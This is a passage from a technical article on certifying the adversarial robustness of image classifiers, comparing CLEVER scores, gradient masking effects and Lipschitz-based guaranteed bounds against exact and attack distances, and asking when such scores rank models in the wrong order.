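| 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.94 | 39% |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.0016 | 99.8% |

Goodfellow's illustration uses δ = 0.2, a value at which CLEVER would not overestimate the distance. Each sampled image would have about 614 coordinates on ramps, where the gradient entries are five times as large as in g. The gradient's l2 length would be about √0.2 × 5 ≈ 2.2 times that of g, so the score would fall by more than half.

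At δ = 10⁻⁶, a ramp multiplies the gradient entry of any coordinate on it by a million. The fitted end-point can't lie below the largest value in the data, so a few such coordinates push the score close to zero. CLEVER overestimates the distance only when δ is well below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ and all the samples miss the ramps.

Goodfellow's theoretical point still holds. For any fixed number of samples, some Lipschitz continuous function gets the maximum score even though a small change to its input can fool it. But this calculation shows that his example needs ramps hundreds of millions of times narrower than those in his illustration.

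### Finite precision and silent failures

Most networks run in 32-bit arithmetic, which can't represent such narrow ramps for most pixel values. At δ = 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, a ramp is about 2.4 × 10⁻¹² wide, while neighbouring 32-bit numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, about 25,000 times the ramp's width. So on a computer, the function with ramps behaves like the original staircase.

Goodfellow extends this observation to all software. He argues that because computers round numbers, every function they evaluate is either constant or changes in jumps, so no network run on a computer satisfies CLEVER's assumptions. Taken literally, this argument would rule out any numerical use of gradients. But rounding usually adds only a small error to the gradients that backpropagation computes, so what matters in practice is when that error becomes large.

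One of Goodfellow's examples is the sigmoid function s(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which approaches 1 as z grows. In 32-bit arithmetic, s(z) rounds to exactly 1 when z is above about 17. The usual formula for the slope, s(1 − s), then gives exactly 0. If a unit computes s(1000x), its output falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as x moves from 0.01 to −0.01, but its computed slope is zero at every x above about 0.017. If CLEVER samples only points in that range, it misses the drop. Goodfellow notes that Brendel and Bethge found in 2017 that saturated sigmoids interfered with attacks on a defended network.

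A user can't tell from a high CLEVER score alone whether the model is robust or the gradients have failed. In the extreme case, the user could notice that all the saved gradients are zero and the score equals R. But if only some units are saturated, the remaining gradients can look normal and still be too small.

Comparing the score with the distance found by an attack may not reveal the error either. If the attack relies on the same masked gradients, it may find only a change much larger than necessary. Both numbers are then too large, and the score may still be below the attack distance, as a user would expect of a lower bound.

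### Replacing the masked gradient

Weng and colleagues replied later in 2018, in the paper that introduced second-order CLEVER. They used Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had developed to attack defences that mask gradients. BPDA runs the network with the staircase in place but computes the gradient as if the staircase left its input unchanged, which is reasonable because h(x) is close to x. CLEVER then records the gradient of g at the rounded image, rather than a gradient of zero.

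The test used DenseNet-121, a 121-layer ImageNet network, with 100 images and 200 batches of 1,024 points. One transformation reduced each colour channel from 8 bits to 3, and the other applied JPEG compression at 75% quality. The table shows average l2 values.

| Target class | No transformation | 3-bit colour | JPEG | CW attack distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner-up | 0.142 | 0.102 | 0.115 | 0.206 |
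| Random | 0.356 | 0.262 | 0.278 | 0.528 |
| Least likely | 0.447 | 0.347 | 0.363 | 0.661 |

The transformations lowered the scores by 19% to 28%. Weng and colleagues concluded that the transformations hadn't made the network more robust and that BPDA had resolved Goodfellow's concern.

For a known transformation that changes the input only slightly, BPDA prevents the false maximum score. But the new score reflects the network after the transformation more than the whole classifier, and it can still exceed the whole classifier's true distance. Suppose a classifier with one input rounds x down to a multiple of 0.125 and then subtracts 0.45 to get the margin. At x = 0.51, the rounded value is 0.5 and the margin is 0.05. BPDA gives a slope of 1, so the score is 0.05. But if x drops just below 0.5, the rounded value becomes 0.375 and the margin becomes −0.075. The true distance is therefore 0.01,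 a fifth of the score, and more samples wouldn't correct the error.

Weng and colleagues also argued that because CLEVER uses the raw class scores, it avoids the form of masking that defensive distillation relies on, in which the final conversion to probabilities saturates. The argument doesn't cover saturated sigmoids inside the network.

The reply's second argument is that CLEVER is meant for designers who know how their network processes its input and can use backpropagation, not for outsiders who have to estimate gradients by comparing outputs at nearby inputs. But backpropagation doesn't give a useful gradient for the staircase either, because the staircase's slope is zero almost everywhere. Knowing the network helps only if the designer recognises the staircase and replaces its gradient. Goodfellow had already accepted that CLEVER might give reasonable estimates if the user knew the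 cause of the masking and could remove it. The reply shows how to do that for two transformations, but not how to detect masking that the user doesn't know about.

### Masking that arises in training

A network can also learn to mask its gradients without any layer that a designer could replace. Gomes (2022) studied this in CIFAR-10 networks in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*. One network was trained on examples from the fast gradient sign method, which changes the input in a single step. It classified 77% of the test images correctly when that method changed each pixel by up to 8/255, but 0% under Croce and Hein's stronger set of attacks with the same limit.

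It is unclear what CLEVER would report for such a network. Gomes measured the gradient of the training loss at each image and found it was, on average, about 36 times as long as the gradient for a network trained against a stronger, multi-step attack. The loss rose steeply near the image and then fell, so the gradient was large but pointed in a poor direction for an attack. CLEVER uses only the gradient's length, so a misleading direction doesn't affect it, and larger gradients lower its score. Weng and colleagues also expected their random points to fall outside small regions of masked gradients. However, Gomes measured the loss's gradient at the image, while CLEVER samples the margin's gradient mostly near the surface of the ball, where it could be very different.

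Gomes also looked for ways to detect masking that need less computation. One of the two most successful compares the direction of a single-step attack with that of a multi-step attack. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.72 for the network trained against the multi-step attack and 0.07 for the masked network. But it was also 0.06 for an ordinary, undefended network. A low value therefore suggests that the gradients are a poor guide for attacks, but it doesn't show whether a high CLEVER score is wrong.

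In *A Geometrical Approach to Evaluate the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) computed CLEVER scores for 1,000 ImageNet images on standard versions of Inception-v3, ResNet-50 and VGG16. They call CLEVER's lower-bound estimates "often incorrect", but their experiment tests whether low scores identify the images on which an attack of a fixed size fools the network, not whether the scores exceed the true distance. The scores of images where the attack succeeded and images where it failed overlapped by 8% to 19% for CLEVER, compared with 1% to 11% for their own measure, which uses information from the attack.

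An overlap means that the score separates vulnerable images imperfectly, which can happen even when the lower bounds are valid. Wang and colleagues also found a few images on which an attack fooled the network at a small size but not at a larger one. The smaller attack proves that the true distance is small, and the larger one failed only because of its direction, so these images don't support their suggestion that a lower bound may not always make sense. There seems to be no published test of CLEVER on networks that learned to mask their gradients, so nobody knows how often it overestimates their distances.

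## How far below the true distance do guaranteed bounds fall?

A guaranteed bound can be loose for two reasons. The computed Lipschitz constant may exceed the exact one, and the exact one may exceed the rate at which the margin really falls on the way to the boundary. As long as the ball's radius doesn't cap the bound, the tightness ratio is the product of two factors:

```
tightness ratio = overestimation factor × slope factor

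overestimation factor = exact constant / computed constant
slope factor = average rate of fall on the shortest path / exact constant
```

Suppose a margin of 3 falls to zero over a true distance of 2, at an average rate of 1.5. If the exact Lipschitz constant is 3 and a method computes 6, the slope factor (1.5/3) and the overestimation factor (3/6) are both 0.5. The bound is 3/6 = 0.5, a quarter of the true distance. A better algorithm could raise the overestimation factor to 1 by removing slack, such as that from ignoring biases. The bound would then be 3/3 = 1, only half the true distance, because the slope factor depends on the network, which the algorithm doesn't change.

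### Steep regions away from the boundary

A function of one variable shows how the slope factor can ruin a bound:

```
g(x) = 1 − x + 9·max(0, −x − 0.5)
```

At x = 0 the margin is 1. To the right it falls with slope −1 and reaches zero at x = 1. To the left it rises, slowly at first and then ten times as fast once x is below −0.5, so it never reaches zero. The true distance from x = 0 to the decision boundary is therefore 1.

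| Radius R | Exact local constant | Margin divided by constant | Guaranteed bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

No radius gives a bound above 0.5. In the earlier one-dimensional examples, the steep part lay on the way to the boundary or beyond it, and a ball that stopped just short of the steep part gave a good bound. Here, any ball large enough to reach the boundary on the right also contains the steep part on the left. Moving left only raises the margin, so it cannot change the prediction, but the steep part still raises the Lipschitz constant, which does not depend on a slope's direction or sign. An image can change in thousands of directions, and a steep region in any of them has the same effect.

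We can recover a little of the loss by using more than one ball. The usual bound assumes that the margin could fall at the ball's highest rate from the very start. But a straight path that has covered a distance t has only met gradients within t of the input. If L(t) is the local constant on the ball of radius t, the guarantee therefore extends to the radius r at which

```
∫ from 0 to r of L(t) dt = margin at the input
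```

In the example, the first 0.5 units use up 0.5 of the margin at a rate of 1. The remaining 0.5 of the margin lasts only 0.05 units at a rate of 10, so the bound is 0.55. This integrated bound needs no cap and is never smaller than the best single-ball bound, but it still counts the harmless slope on the left.

Xu and Sivaranjani published enough numbers to try this on a real network. They trained an MNIST classifier with three hidden layers of 128 units, penalizing its gradients to make it more robust. They then bounded its l2 Lipschitz constant on balls around 20 points, with eight radii from 1/2 to 1/256.

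| Bound | Mean guaranteed l2 distance |
|---|---|
| Norm product | 0.0020 |
| R = 1/2 for every point | 0.0079 |
| R = 1/64 for every point | 0.0116 |
| R = 1/256 for every point | 0.0038 |
| Best of the eight radii for each point | 0.0122 |
| Integrated over the eight radii | 0.0170 |

The last row follows from Xu and Sivaranjani's published constants if each step between two radii uses the constant of the larger ball, though they didn't compute it themselves. It improves on the best single radius by 39% and needs no further network computations. The best radius was 1/64 for 13 of the points and ranged from 1/256 to 1/32 for the others. The cap determined the result for eight points, so trying radii between the eight tested would also have helped.

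The remaining gap may be large. Xu and Sivaranjani also attacked the network with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly follows the gradient and pulls the image back into the allowed ball. The network misclassified 4.25% of test images with changes of up to 0.5, compared with 1.87% with changes of up to 1/256. So the attack failed on most images even when it was allowed changes more than 20 times the largest single-ball guarantee, 0.021. But a failed attack does not prove that the boundary is farther away, and Xu and Sivaranjani did not compute exact distances.

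### Corners in the decision boundary

The slope factor can be small even if the gradient has the same length everywhere. Leino (2023), in *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification*, traces this loss to the shape of piecewise-linear functions, which include all ReLU networks.

For a chosen l2 radius ε, the robust frontier contains the inputs whose true distance is exactly ε, and the certified frontier contains those whose guaranteed bound is exactly ε. With a global constant L, the certified frontier is the set where the margin equals εL. If the margin is piecewise linear, this set consists of flat pieces. But the robust frontier bends smoothly around corners of the decision boundary, just as the points one centimetre from the corner of a table form an arc. So the two frontiers can't match everywhere.

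Leino's example corresponds to the two-class margin max(x₁, x₂), whose decision boundary consists of two half-lines that meet at a right angle at the origin. The gradient has length 1 wherever it exists, so the exact Lipschitz constant is 1, and the guaranteed bound at an input with a positive margin is the margin itself. At (0.3, 0.3) the bound is 0.3, but the nearest boundary point is the origin, at a distance of 0.42, which gives a tightness ratio of 0.71. All of the loss comes from the slope factor, because the gradient points along one axis while the shortest path runs diagonally.

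More dimensions make the loss worse. With the margin max(x₁, …, x_d), an input whose coordinates are all equal and positive has a tightness ratio of 1/√d, or 0.1 for d = 100. Leino also considers the cube in which every coordinate lies between 0 and ε. None of the points inside it have a guaranteed bound of ε, but only those within ε of the corner really lack that much robustness. Their share of the cube's volume is

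```
π^(d/2) / ( Γ(d/2 + 1) · 2^d )
```

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial. The share is 79% for d = 2, 52% for d = 3 and 0.25% for d = 10. In ten dimensions, almost every point in the cube is robust at radius ε without a proof. This is a thought experiment about a corner where d flat pieces meet at right angles. Leino doesn't measure how many such corners trained networks have near their data.

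Local constants don't help in this example, because the gradient has length 1 in every ball. Leino proves that for some boundaries no piecewise-linear network can give an exact bound at every input, even with exact local constants. A piecewise-linear function has a finite number of slopes, so its local constant can change only in jumps. Two neighbouring inputs on either side of a jump, both at a true distance of exactly ε, have almost equal margins but different constants, so dividing the margin by the constant can't give ε for both. If the constant doesn't jump anywhere on the robust frontier, it is the same along all of it, and the argument for a global constant applies.

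The boundary alone doesn't cause the problem, however, because for any Lipschitz classifier, Leino constructs another with the same predictions and exact bounds. Like the exact two-class margin described earlier, the predicted class's score equals the input's distance from the boundary. Every other class's score is zero. The difference between any two of these scores never changes by more than the input does. Within one class's region, this holds because moving a certain length can't change the distance to the boundary by more than that length. A straight line between two regions crosses the boundary, so the distances from the boundary at its two ends add up to no more than its length.

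For the corner, the new margin is √(x₁² + x₂²) where both coordinates are positive. A ReLU network can only approximate this curved function with many flat pieces. To see how many units that takes, Leino generated two-dimensional data with one class curving around the corner at exactly the certification radius. He trained networks on it using a method that rewards certifiable predictions. The networks had one hidden layer and MinMax activations, which sort pairs of values and are also piecewise linear.

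Two hidden units are enough to represent the ideal boundary. A trained network with 20 units had higher certified robust accuracy than the minimal two-unit construction, but only a network with 200 units came close to 100%. The smaller networks learned a blunter corner as a compromise, so on real data part of the limitation may show up as lower accuracy instead of loose bounds. Leino also points out that training rounds off the margin only near corners that affect training images, so a test image near another corner may get a loose bound even if its prediction is robust. He suggests smooth activation functions as a remedy.

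### Measurements against exact distances

In their paper on fast certified bounds, Weng and colleagues used Reluplex to compute the true distances for two small MNIST networks. The two-layer network has one hidden layer of 20 ReLUs, and the three-layer network has two such layers. Reluplex took between 38 seconds and 6 minutes per image on the two-layer network, depending on the target class, and between 4.7 and 12.6 hours on the three-layer network. Fast-Lip took less than a hundredth of a second on either.

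The comparison includes three methods that bound the margin directly, without a Lipschitz constant. Fast-Lin bounds each uncertain ReLU between the same two parallel lines that Fast-Lip uses to find input ranges, then computes the lowest margin those lines allow. LP allows each uncertain ReLU any output in the smallest convex region around its graph, and finds the lowest margin with a linear program. LP-Full also uses linear programs to find the ranges in the hidden layers. The table shows average l-infinity distances over 100 images.

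| Layers, target class | Fast-Lip | Fast-Lin | LP | LP-Full | CLEVER | Exact | CW attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, runner-up | 0.0167 | 0.0191 | 0.0197 | 0.0197 | 0.0235 | 0.0415 | 0.0438 |
| 2, random | 0.0270 | 0.0309 | 0.0319 | 0.0319 | 0.0428 | 0.0777 | 0.0806 |
| 2, least likely | 0.0398 | 0.0448 | 0.0462 | 0.0462 | 0.0662 | 0.1171 | 0.1224 |
| 3, runner-up | 0.0094 | 0.0158 | 0.0168 | 0.0171 | 0.0223 | 0.0423 | 0.0479 |
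| 3, random | 0.0142 | 0.0229 | 0.0241 | 0.0246 | 0.0385 | 0.0682 | 0.0811 |
| 3, least likely | 0.0196 | 0.0304 | 0.0319 | 0.0326 | 0.0566 | 0.1045 | 0.1121 |

Dividing each average by the exact one gives these ratios:

| Layers, target class | Fast-Lip | Fast-Lin | LP | LP-Full | CLEVER | CW attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, runner-up | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 1.06 |
| 2, random | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 1.04 |
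| 2, least likely | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.57 | 1.05 |
| 3, runner-up | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 1.13 |
| 3, random | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 1.19 |
| 3, least likely | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 1.07 |

The paper's appendix describes the bounds from Fast-Lin and LP as two to three times smaller than the exact distance. That is roughly right, although the factor reaches 3.4 for Fast-Lin with the least likely class. The abstract makes the same claim for Fast-Lip, but it is wrong for the three-layer network, where Fast-Lip's bounds are 4.5 to 5.3 times smaller than the exact distance.

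Fast-Lip and Fast-Lin compute their ranges in the same way, so comparing them shows how much using a Lipschitz constant loosens the bound. With random targets, the ratio falls only from 0.40 for Fast-Lin to 0.35 for Fast-Lip on the two-layer network, but from 0.34 to 0.21 on the three-layer one.

Weng and colleagues didn't compute exact Lipschitz constants, so their results don't separate the two factors. CLEVER's estimated constants allow a rough guess. If they were correct, the slope factor would be about 0.55 on both networks. For random targets, Fast-Lip's overestimation factor would be 0.63 with two layers and 0.37 with three, so the extra layer would have loosened only the computed constant. But CLEVER's constant was 37% too low on the small digit classifiers for which Jordan and Dimakis computed exact ones. An error of that size would put the slope factor near 0.35 and mean that Fast-Lip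 barely overestimated the constant on the two-layer network. The slope factor can't be much lower there, because an exact constant would give a bound at least as large as Fast-Lip's. So even with the exact constant, the bound on this network might be only a third to a half of the true distance.

The next table gives ratios for random targets on the same two networks. Reluplex handles only the l-infinity norm in these experiments, so these ratios use attack distances and may be too low.

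| Layers, norm | Fast-Lip | Fast-Lin | LP | LP-Full | CLEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, l-infinity | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| 2, l2 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| 2, l1 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| 3, l-infinity | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| 3, l2 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| 3, l1 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

Fast-Lip gives the largest guaranteed bound for l1 changes on the two-layer network. This is probably because the dual norm of l1 is the largest entry of the gradient, so Fast-Lip doesn't have to add worst cases from different ReLU patterns. In the earlier three-ReLU network, its limits for the two gradient entries were 3 and 2. Their sum, 5, is larger than the exact constant of 4 for l-infinity changes, but their maximum, 3, is the exact constant for l1 changes on a ball of the same radius.

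For l2 changes on the two-layer network, the average LP-Full bound is larger than the average CLEVER score. This is possible because a method that bounds the margin directly avoids the slope factor, so it can guarantee a larger distance than even the exact Lipschitz constant would.

### Easier networks and a search that starts from the Lipschitz bound

Fast-Lip did much better in a later comparison. *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis, 2019) introduced GeoCert, an exact method for ReLU networks that works in any lp norm with p ≥ 1. It relies on such networks dividing the input space into regions with flat sides and being linear in each.

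GeoCert starts in the region that contains the input and lists that region's walls in order of distance from the input. It repeatedly takes the nearest wall from the list. If that wall lies on the decision boundary, its distance is the true distance. Otherwise GeoCert adds the walls of the region on its other side. The distance to the nearest wall on the list is always a valid lower bound, so a user can stop the search at any time and still have a guaranteed bound.

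To shorten the search, Jordan and colleagues add a Lipschitz bound to the distance. For a point y on a wall, they use

```
‖x₀ − y‖ + min over rivals j of  g_j(y) / L_j
```

The second term is a guaranteed lower bound on the distance from y to the boundary. Walls where the margin is still large move down the list, so GeoCert may never need to search the regions behind them. With this ordering, the search starts at Fast-Lip's bound and raises it until it equals the true distance.

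Jordan and colleagues tested the methods on 128 images, using networks that only distinguish the digits 1 and 7. They trained the networks with a penalty on the absolute values of the weights. A mixed-integer solver found the same exact distances as GeoCert.

| Units in the hidden layers | Norm | Fast-Lip | Exact | Tightness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 20 | l-infinity | 0.132 | 0.187 | 0.71 |
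| 10, 50, 10 | l-infinity | 0.136 | 0.191 | 0.71 |
| 20, 20 | l2 | 1.319 | 1.607 | 0.82 |
| 10, 50, 10 | l2 | 1.289 | 1.555 | 0.83 |

The 1-versus-7 network with two hidden layers of 20 units has the same hidden layers as Weng and colleagues' three-layer network, on which Fast-Lip's l-infinity ratio was only about 0.2. The true distances are larger on the 1-versus-7 network, which should make them harder to prove, but the bound is far tighter. The weight penalty or the easier task could explain this, but the experiment changes both at once. Either way, a tightness ratio measured on one network may be badly wrong for another of the same size.

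The exact methods soon become too slow as the network grows. With a third hidden layer of 20 units, neither GeoCert nor the mixed-integer solver finished within the limit of five minutes per image. In that time, GeoCert raised Fast-Lip's l2 bound on five randomly chosen images by between 3% and 28%. Because GeoCert's results are also lower bounds, Fast-Lip's tightness ratio is at most 0.78 to 0.97, depending on the image.

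These experiments also test the accuracy of attack distances, which are used elsewhere in place of true distances. On Weng and colleagues' small networks, the l-infinity attack distances were only 4% to 19% above the exact values. Jordan and colleagues found a bigger error for l2, with exact distances on average 31.6% smaller than those from the CW attack. At that average, an attack distance would be nearly one and a half times the true distance, and a tightness ratio of 0.83 would appear as 0.57 when calculated with the attack distance.

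### Depth, width and radius

No exact distances are available for the larger networks in Weng and colleagues' paper, so the following table gives each average bound as a percentage of the average attack distance. The targets are random classes. The MNIST networks and the seven-layer CIFAR-10 network have 1,024 units per layer, and the other two CIFAR-10 networks have 2,048. LP was too slow for networks with more than three layers.

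| Network | Norm | Norm product | Fast-Lip | Fast-Lin | LP | CLEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers | l-infinity | 2.0% | 19% | 24% | 26% | 55% |
| MNIST, 3 layers | l-infinity | 0.05% | 8.3% | 15% | 16% | 48% |
| MNIST, 4 layers | l-infinity | 0.01% | 2.0% | 6.3% | – | 61% |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers | l-infinity | under 0.03% | 1.3% | 7.2% | – | 63% |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers | l-infinity | under 0.03% | 0.4% | 4.8% | – | 70% |
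| CIFAR-10, 7 layers | l-infinity | under 0.03% | 0.4% | 6.1% | – | 51% |
| MNIST, 2 layers | l2 | 21% | 31% | 34% | 40% | 68% |
| MNIST, 3 layers | l2 | 5.0% | 13% | 22% | 24% | 61% |
| MNIST, 4 layers | l2 | 9.4% | 3.4% | 10% | – | 75% |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers | l2 | 0.4% | 1.5% | 8.1% | – | 67% |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers | l2 | 1.4% | 0.4% | 5.4% | – | 77% |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers | l2 | 0.03% | 0.4% | 6.1% | – | 53% |

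On MNIST, Fast-Lip's l-infinity bound falls from about 20% of the attack distance with two layers to 2% with four. Fast-Lin's bound falls less, and on the CIFAR-10 networks it stays between 5% and 8% of the attack distance. Weng and colleagues explain that in deep networks most ReLUs in the last few layers become uncertain, which makes Fast-Lip too conservative. A weak attack could overestimate the true distance and so account for some of the gap, but it is unlikely to account for a factor of 50.

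The norm product gives larger average l2 bounds than Fast-Lip on two networks in Weng and colleagues' own results, although they conclude that Fast-Lip is better because it uses a local constant. On the four-layer MNIST network, the norm product guarantees an average distance of 0.177 and Fast-Lip only 0.065. On the six-layer CIFAR-10 network, the averages are 0.011 and 0.003. For the least likely class on the four-layer network, the norm product also beats Fast-Lin, by 0.237 to 0.207. If nearly every ReLU is uncertain, the ball provides little local information, and Fast-Lip bounds each gradient entry separately, which discards the cancellation between positive and negative weights that a matrix norm takes into account. Since both bounds are guaranteed and the norm product takes almost no compute, a user can calculate both and keep the larger.

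The CLEVER scores stay between 48% and 77% of the attack distance at every depth. If an exact local Lipschitz constant would give similar values, nearly all of the looseness in the deep networks would come from overestimating that constant. But CLEVER may have missed the steepest gradients, so the slope factor may be much worse than it appears from these scores.

The guarantees are also looser for wider networks. With 20 units per layer, Fast-Lip's average l-infinity bound was 33% of the attack distance for the two-layer MNIST network and 18% for the three-layer one. With 1,024 units per layer, the same percentages were 19% and 8%. CLEVER's percentages hardly changed. Weng and colleagues chose the learning rate and weight penalty separately for each network, so width may not be the only cause.

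The bounds also become looser as the boundary gets farther away. On the seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, the average l2 attack distance is 0.39 for the runner-up class and 1.37 for the least likely class. Fast-Lip's bound rises much less, from 0.0031 to 0.0047, so it is 0.8% of the attack distance for the runner-up class but only 0.3% for the least likely class.

Xu and Sivaranjani's experiments show how strongly a ball's radius and the network's depth interact. They bounded the l2 Lipschitz constant of three networks, each with five inputs and 128 units per layer, on balls of different radii around the same point. The table gives the bounds from their most accurate method, divided by the norm of the gradient at the centre.

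| Radius | 5 layers | 30 layers | 60 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | 6 × 10⁸ | 2 × 10¹⁹ |
| 1/5 | 6.9 | 6 × 10⁷ | 1 × 10¹⁷ |
| 1/25 | 4.0 | 5.9 | 4.6 |
| 1/125 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

Depth makes almost no difference to the bound on the Lipschitz constant at a radius of 1/25, but at 1/5 the 60-layer bound is extremely large. The true constant may also grow, but we don't know its exact value at these radii, so we can't tell how much of the increase is real. Either way, in the deeper networks, the distance guaranteed by a single ball around this point can barely exceed 1/25 unless the margin is very large compared with the gradient at the centre.

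### How training changes the gap

Adversarial training raises the guaranteed bounds substantially, so the bounds depend on more than a network's depth and width. Weng and colleagues trained three- and four-layer MNIST networks on images that an attack had changed by up to 0.3 per pixel. The table shows average l-infinity bounds for random targets.

| Network and training | Fast-Lip | Fast-Lin | Fast-Lip divided by Fast-Lin |
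|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, ordinary | 0.012 | 0.022 | 0.55 |
| 3 layers, defensive distillation | 0.025 | 0.038 | 0.65 |
| 3 layers, adversarial | 0.116 | 0.173 | 0.67 |
| 4 layers, ordinary | 0.0015 | 0.0082 | 0.18 |
| 4 layers, defensive distillation | 0.0078 | 0.020 | 0.38 |
| 4 layers, adversarial | 0.050 | 0.112 | 0.45 |

Fast-Lip's bound grew by a factor of about 10 on the three-layer network and 35 on the four-layer one. The paper gives no exact or attack distances for these networks, so part of the increase may reflect a more distant boundary and part a tighter bound. The last column divides Fast-Lip's average bound by Fast-Lin's. Because the true distance can't be smaller than Fast-Lin's bound, this ratio is an upper limit on Fast-Lip's average as a fraction of the average true distance. On the four-layer network, the limit is 0.18 after ordinary training and 0.45 after adversarial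 training. Fast-Lip's bound also grew by a larger factor than Fast-Lin's on both networks, which a more distant boundary alone wouldn't explain. Adversarial training therefore seems to have reduced the extra loss from using a Lipschitz constant, although Fast-Lip's average bound on the four-layer network was still less than half the average true distance.

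## When do these scores rank models in the wrong order?

A bound far below the true distance can still help in choosing between two models, as long as it falls short by about the same factor for both. The measurements in the previous section suggest that the factor often differs. Fast-Lip's tightness ratio for l-infinity changes was about 0.2 on one small digit classifier and 0.7 on another with the same hidden layers. When the ratio varies this much, the model with the higher score may have the closer boundary.

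### The condition

A model's score is its tightness ratio times its true distance. Suppose model A is more robust than model B, so A has the larger true distance. A still gets the lower score if

```
ratio_A × distance_A  <  ratio_B × distance_B
```

Dividing both sides by ratio_A × distance_B gives the condition for a wrong ranking:

```
ratio_B / ratio_A  >  distance_A / distance_B
```

With invented numbers:

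| Model | True distance | Tightness ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Model A is twice as robust as model B, but B gets the higher score because its ratio of lower bound to true distance is five times as large. If the two models had the same ratio, their order would be correct however loose the bounds were. With both ratios at 0.1, for example, A would score 0.10 and B would score 0.05.

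The condition also implies that if every tightness ratio in a group of models lies between r_min and r_max, the scores correctly order any two models whose true distances differ by a factor of more than r_max/r_min. For example, if the ratios lie between 0.3 and 0.6, the scores can misorder two models only when their true distances are within a factor of two of each other. Similarly, if model A's score is more than r_max/r_min times model B's, A is more robust.

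Guaranteed bounds seem to misrank Hein and Andriushchenko's kernel methods on MNIST. The cross-Lipschitz regularizer gave a larger average attack distance than the standard regularizer but a smaller average bound. If we treat the attack distances as the true distances, the tightness ratios differ by a factor of 2.1 and the distances by a factor of only 1.6, so the difference in tightness is large enough to reverse the ranking. But the attack may have been weak, so the true order is unknown.

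### Two comparisons with exact distances

Exact distances remove that doubt, and two experiments from the previous section provide them. The first, in Weng and colleagues' paper on fast certified bounds, compares MNIST networks with one and two hidden layers of 20 ReLUs. The table shows average l-infinity distances, with the larger value in each pair in bold.

| Target class and network | Exact | Fast-Lip | CLEVER | CW attack |
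|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner-up, one hidden layer | 0.0415 | **0.0167** | **0.0235** | 0.0438 |
| Runner-up, two hidden layers | **0.0423** | 0.0094 | 0.0223 | **0.0479** |
| Random, one hidden layer | **0.0777** | **0.0270** | **0.0428** | 0.0806 |
| Random, two hidden layers | 0.0682 | 0.0142 | 0.0385 | **0.0811** |

When the target is the runner-up class, the network with two hidden layers is slightly more robust than the one with one hidden layer, but its Fast-Lip bound is only a little over half as large. Fast-Lin, the two methods based on linear programs and CLEVER also rank the networks in the wrong order, and only the attack ranks them correctly. With random targets, the network with one hidden layer is 14% more robust. All the bounds and estimates rank it first, but the attack ranks it second.

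The exact averages for the runner-up differ by only 2% over 100 images, so other images might reverse their order. But for these images, the table shows that either kind of measure can rank the models in the wrong order.

In the second experiment, Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis compared two networks that distinguish the digits 1 and 7. The exact distances differed by only 2% in l-infinity and 3% in l2, but Fast-Lip ranked the networks correctly in both norms. Its bounds were up to 29% too small, but the ranking was still correct because they were too small by almost the same factor for both networks.

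### A test that settles some pairs

Without exact distances, we can still prove that A is more robust than B if A's guaranteed bound is larger than B's attack distance. A's true distance is at least its bound, and B's true distance is at most its attack distance, so

```
distance_A  ≥  bound_A  >  attack_B  ≥  distance_B
```

The test also works for averages over a set of images, provided the attack on B succeeded on every image. A failed attack gives no upper limit for that image, and leaving the image out could make B's average too small.

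In the example with A and B, suppose an attack on B succeeds at a distance of 0.55 and an attack on A at 1.1. A's bound is 0.10 and B's is 0.25. Neither bound exceeds the other model's attack distance, so we don't know which model is more robust, even though the scores differ by a factor of 2.5. If a better method raised A's bound to 0.60, that bound would exceed B's attack distance, proving that A is more robust and that the original scores ranked the two models wrongly.

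The test succeeds only if A is much more robust than B or the measurements are tight. If A's tightness ratio is r and B's attack distance is s times its true distance, A must be more than s/r times as robust as B. With s = 1.1, that factor is 2.75 when r = 0.4 and 110 when r = 0.01. Most deep networks that weren't trained to have good bounds have a small r, so the test will rank few pairs of them, if any.

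A similar test compares accuracies at a fixed radius. As Brau and colleagues note, certified robust accuracy is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound, because an attack can miss adversarial examples. If A correctly classifies 45% of test images with a guaranteed distance of at least 0.5, and B has 40% accuracy under an attack limited to changes of 0.5, then A is more robust at that radius.

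A CLEVER score can't take the place of the guaranteed bound in either test, because it may exceed the true distance.

### The order of models in the CLEVER paper

Weng and colleagues published average CLEVER scores and attack distances for the same networks, so we can compare the two rankings. In their abstract, they describe the scores as aligned with the distances found by strong attacks. The table below shows untargeted l2 averages, sorted by attack distance within each group.

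| Network | CW distance | CLEVER score | Score divided by distance | Place by CLEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, distilled | 1.548 | 0.865 | 0.56 | 1 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 1.500 | 0.721 | 0.48 | 4 |
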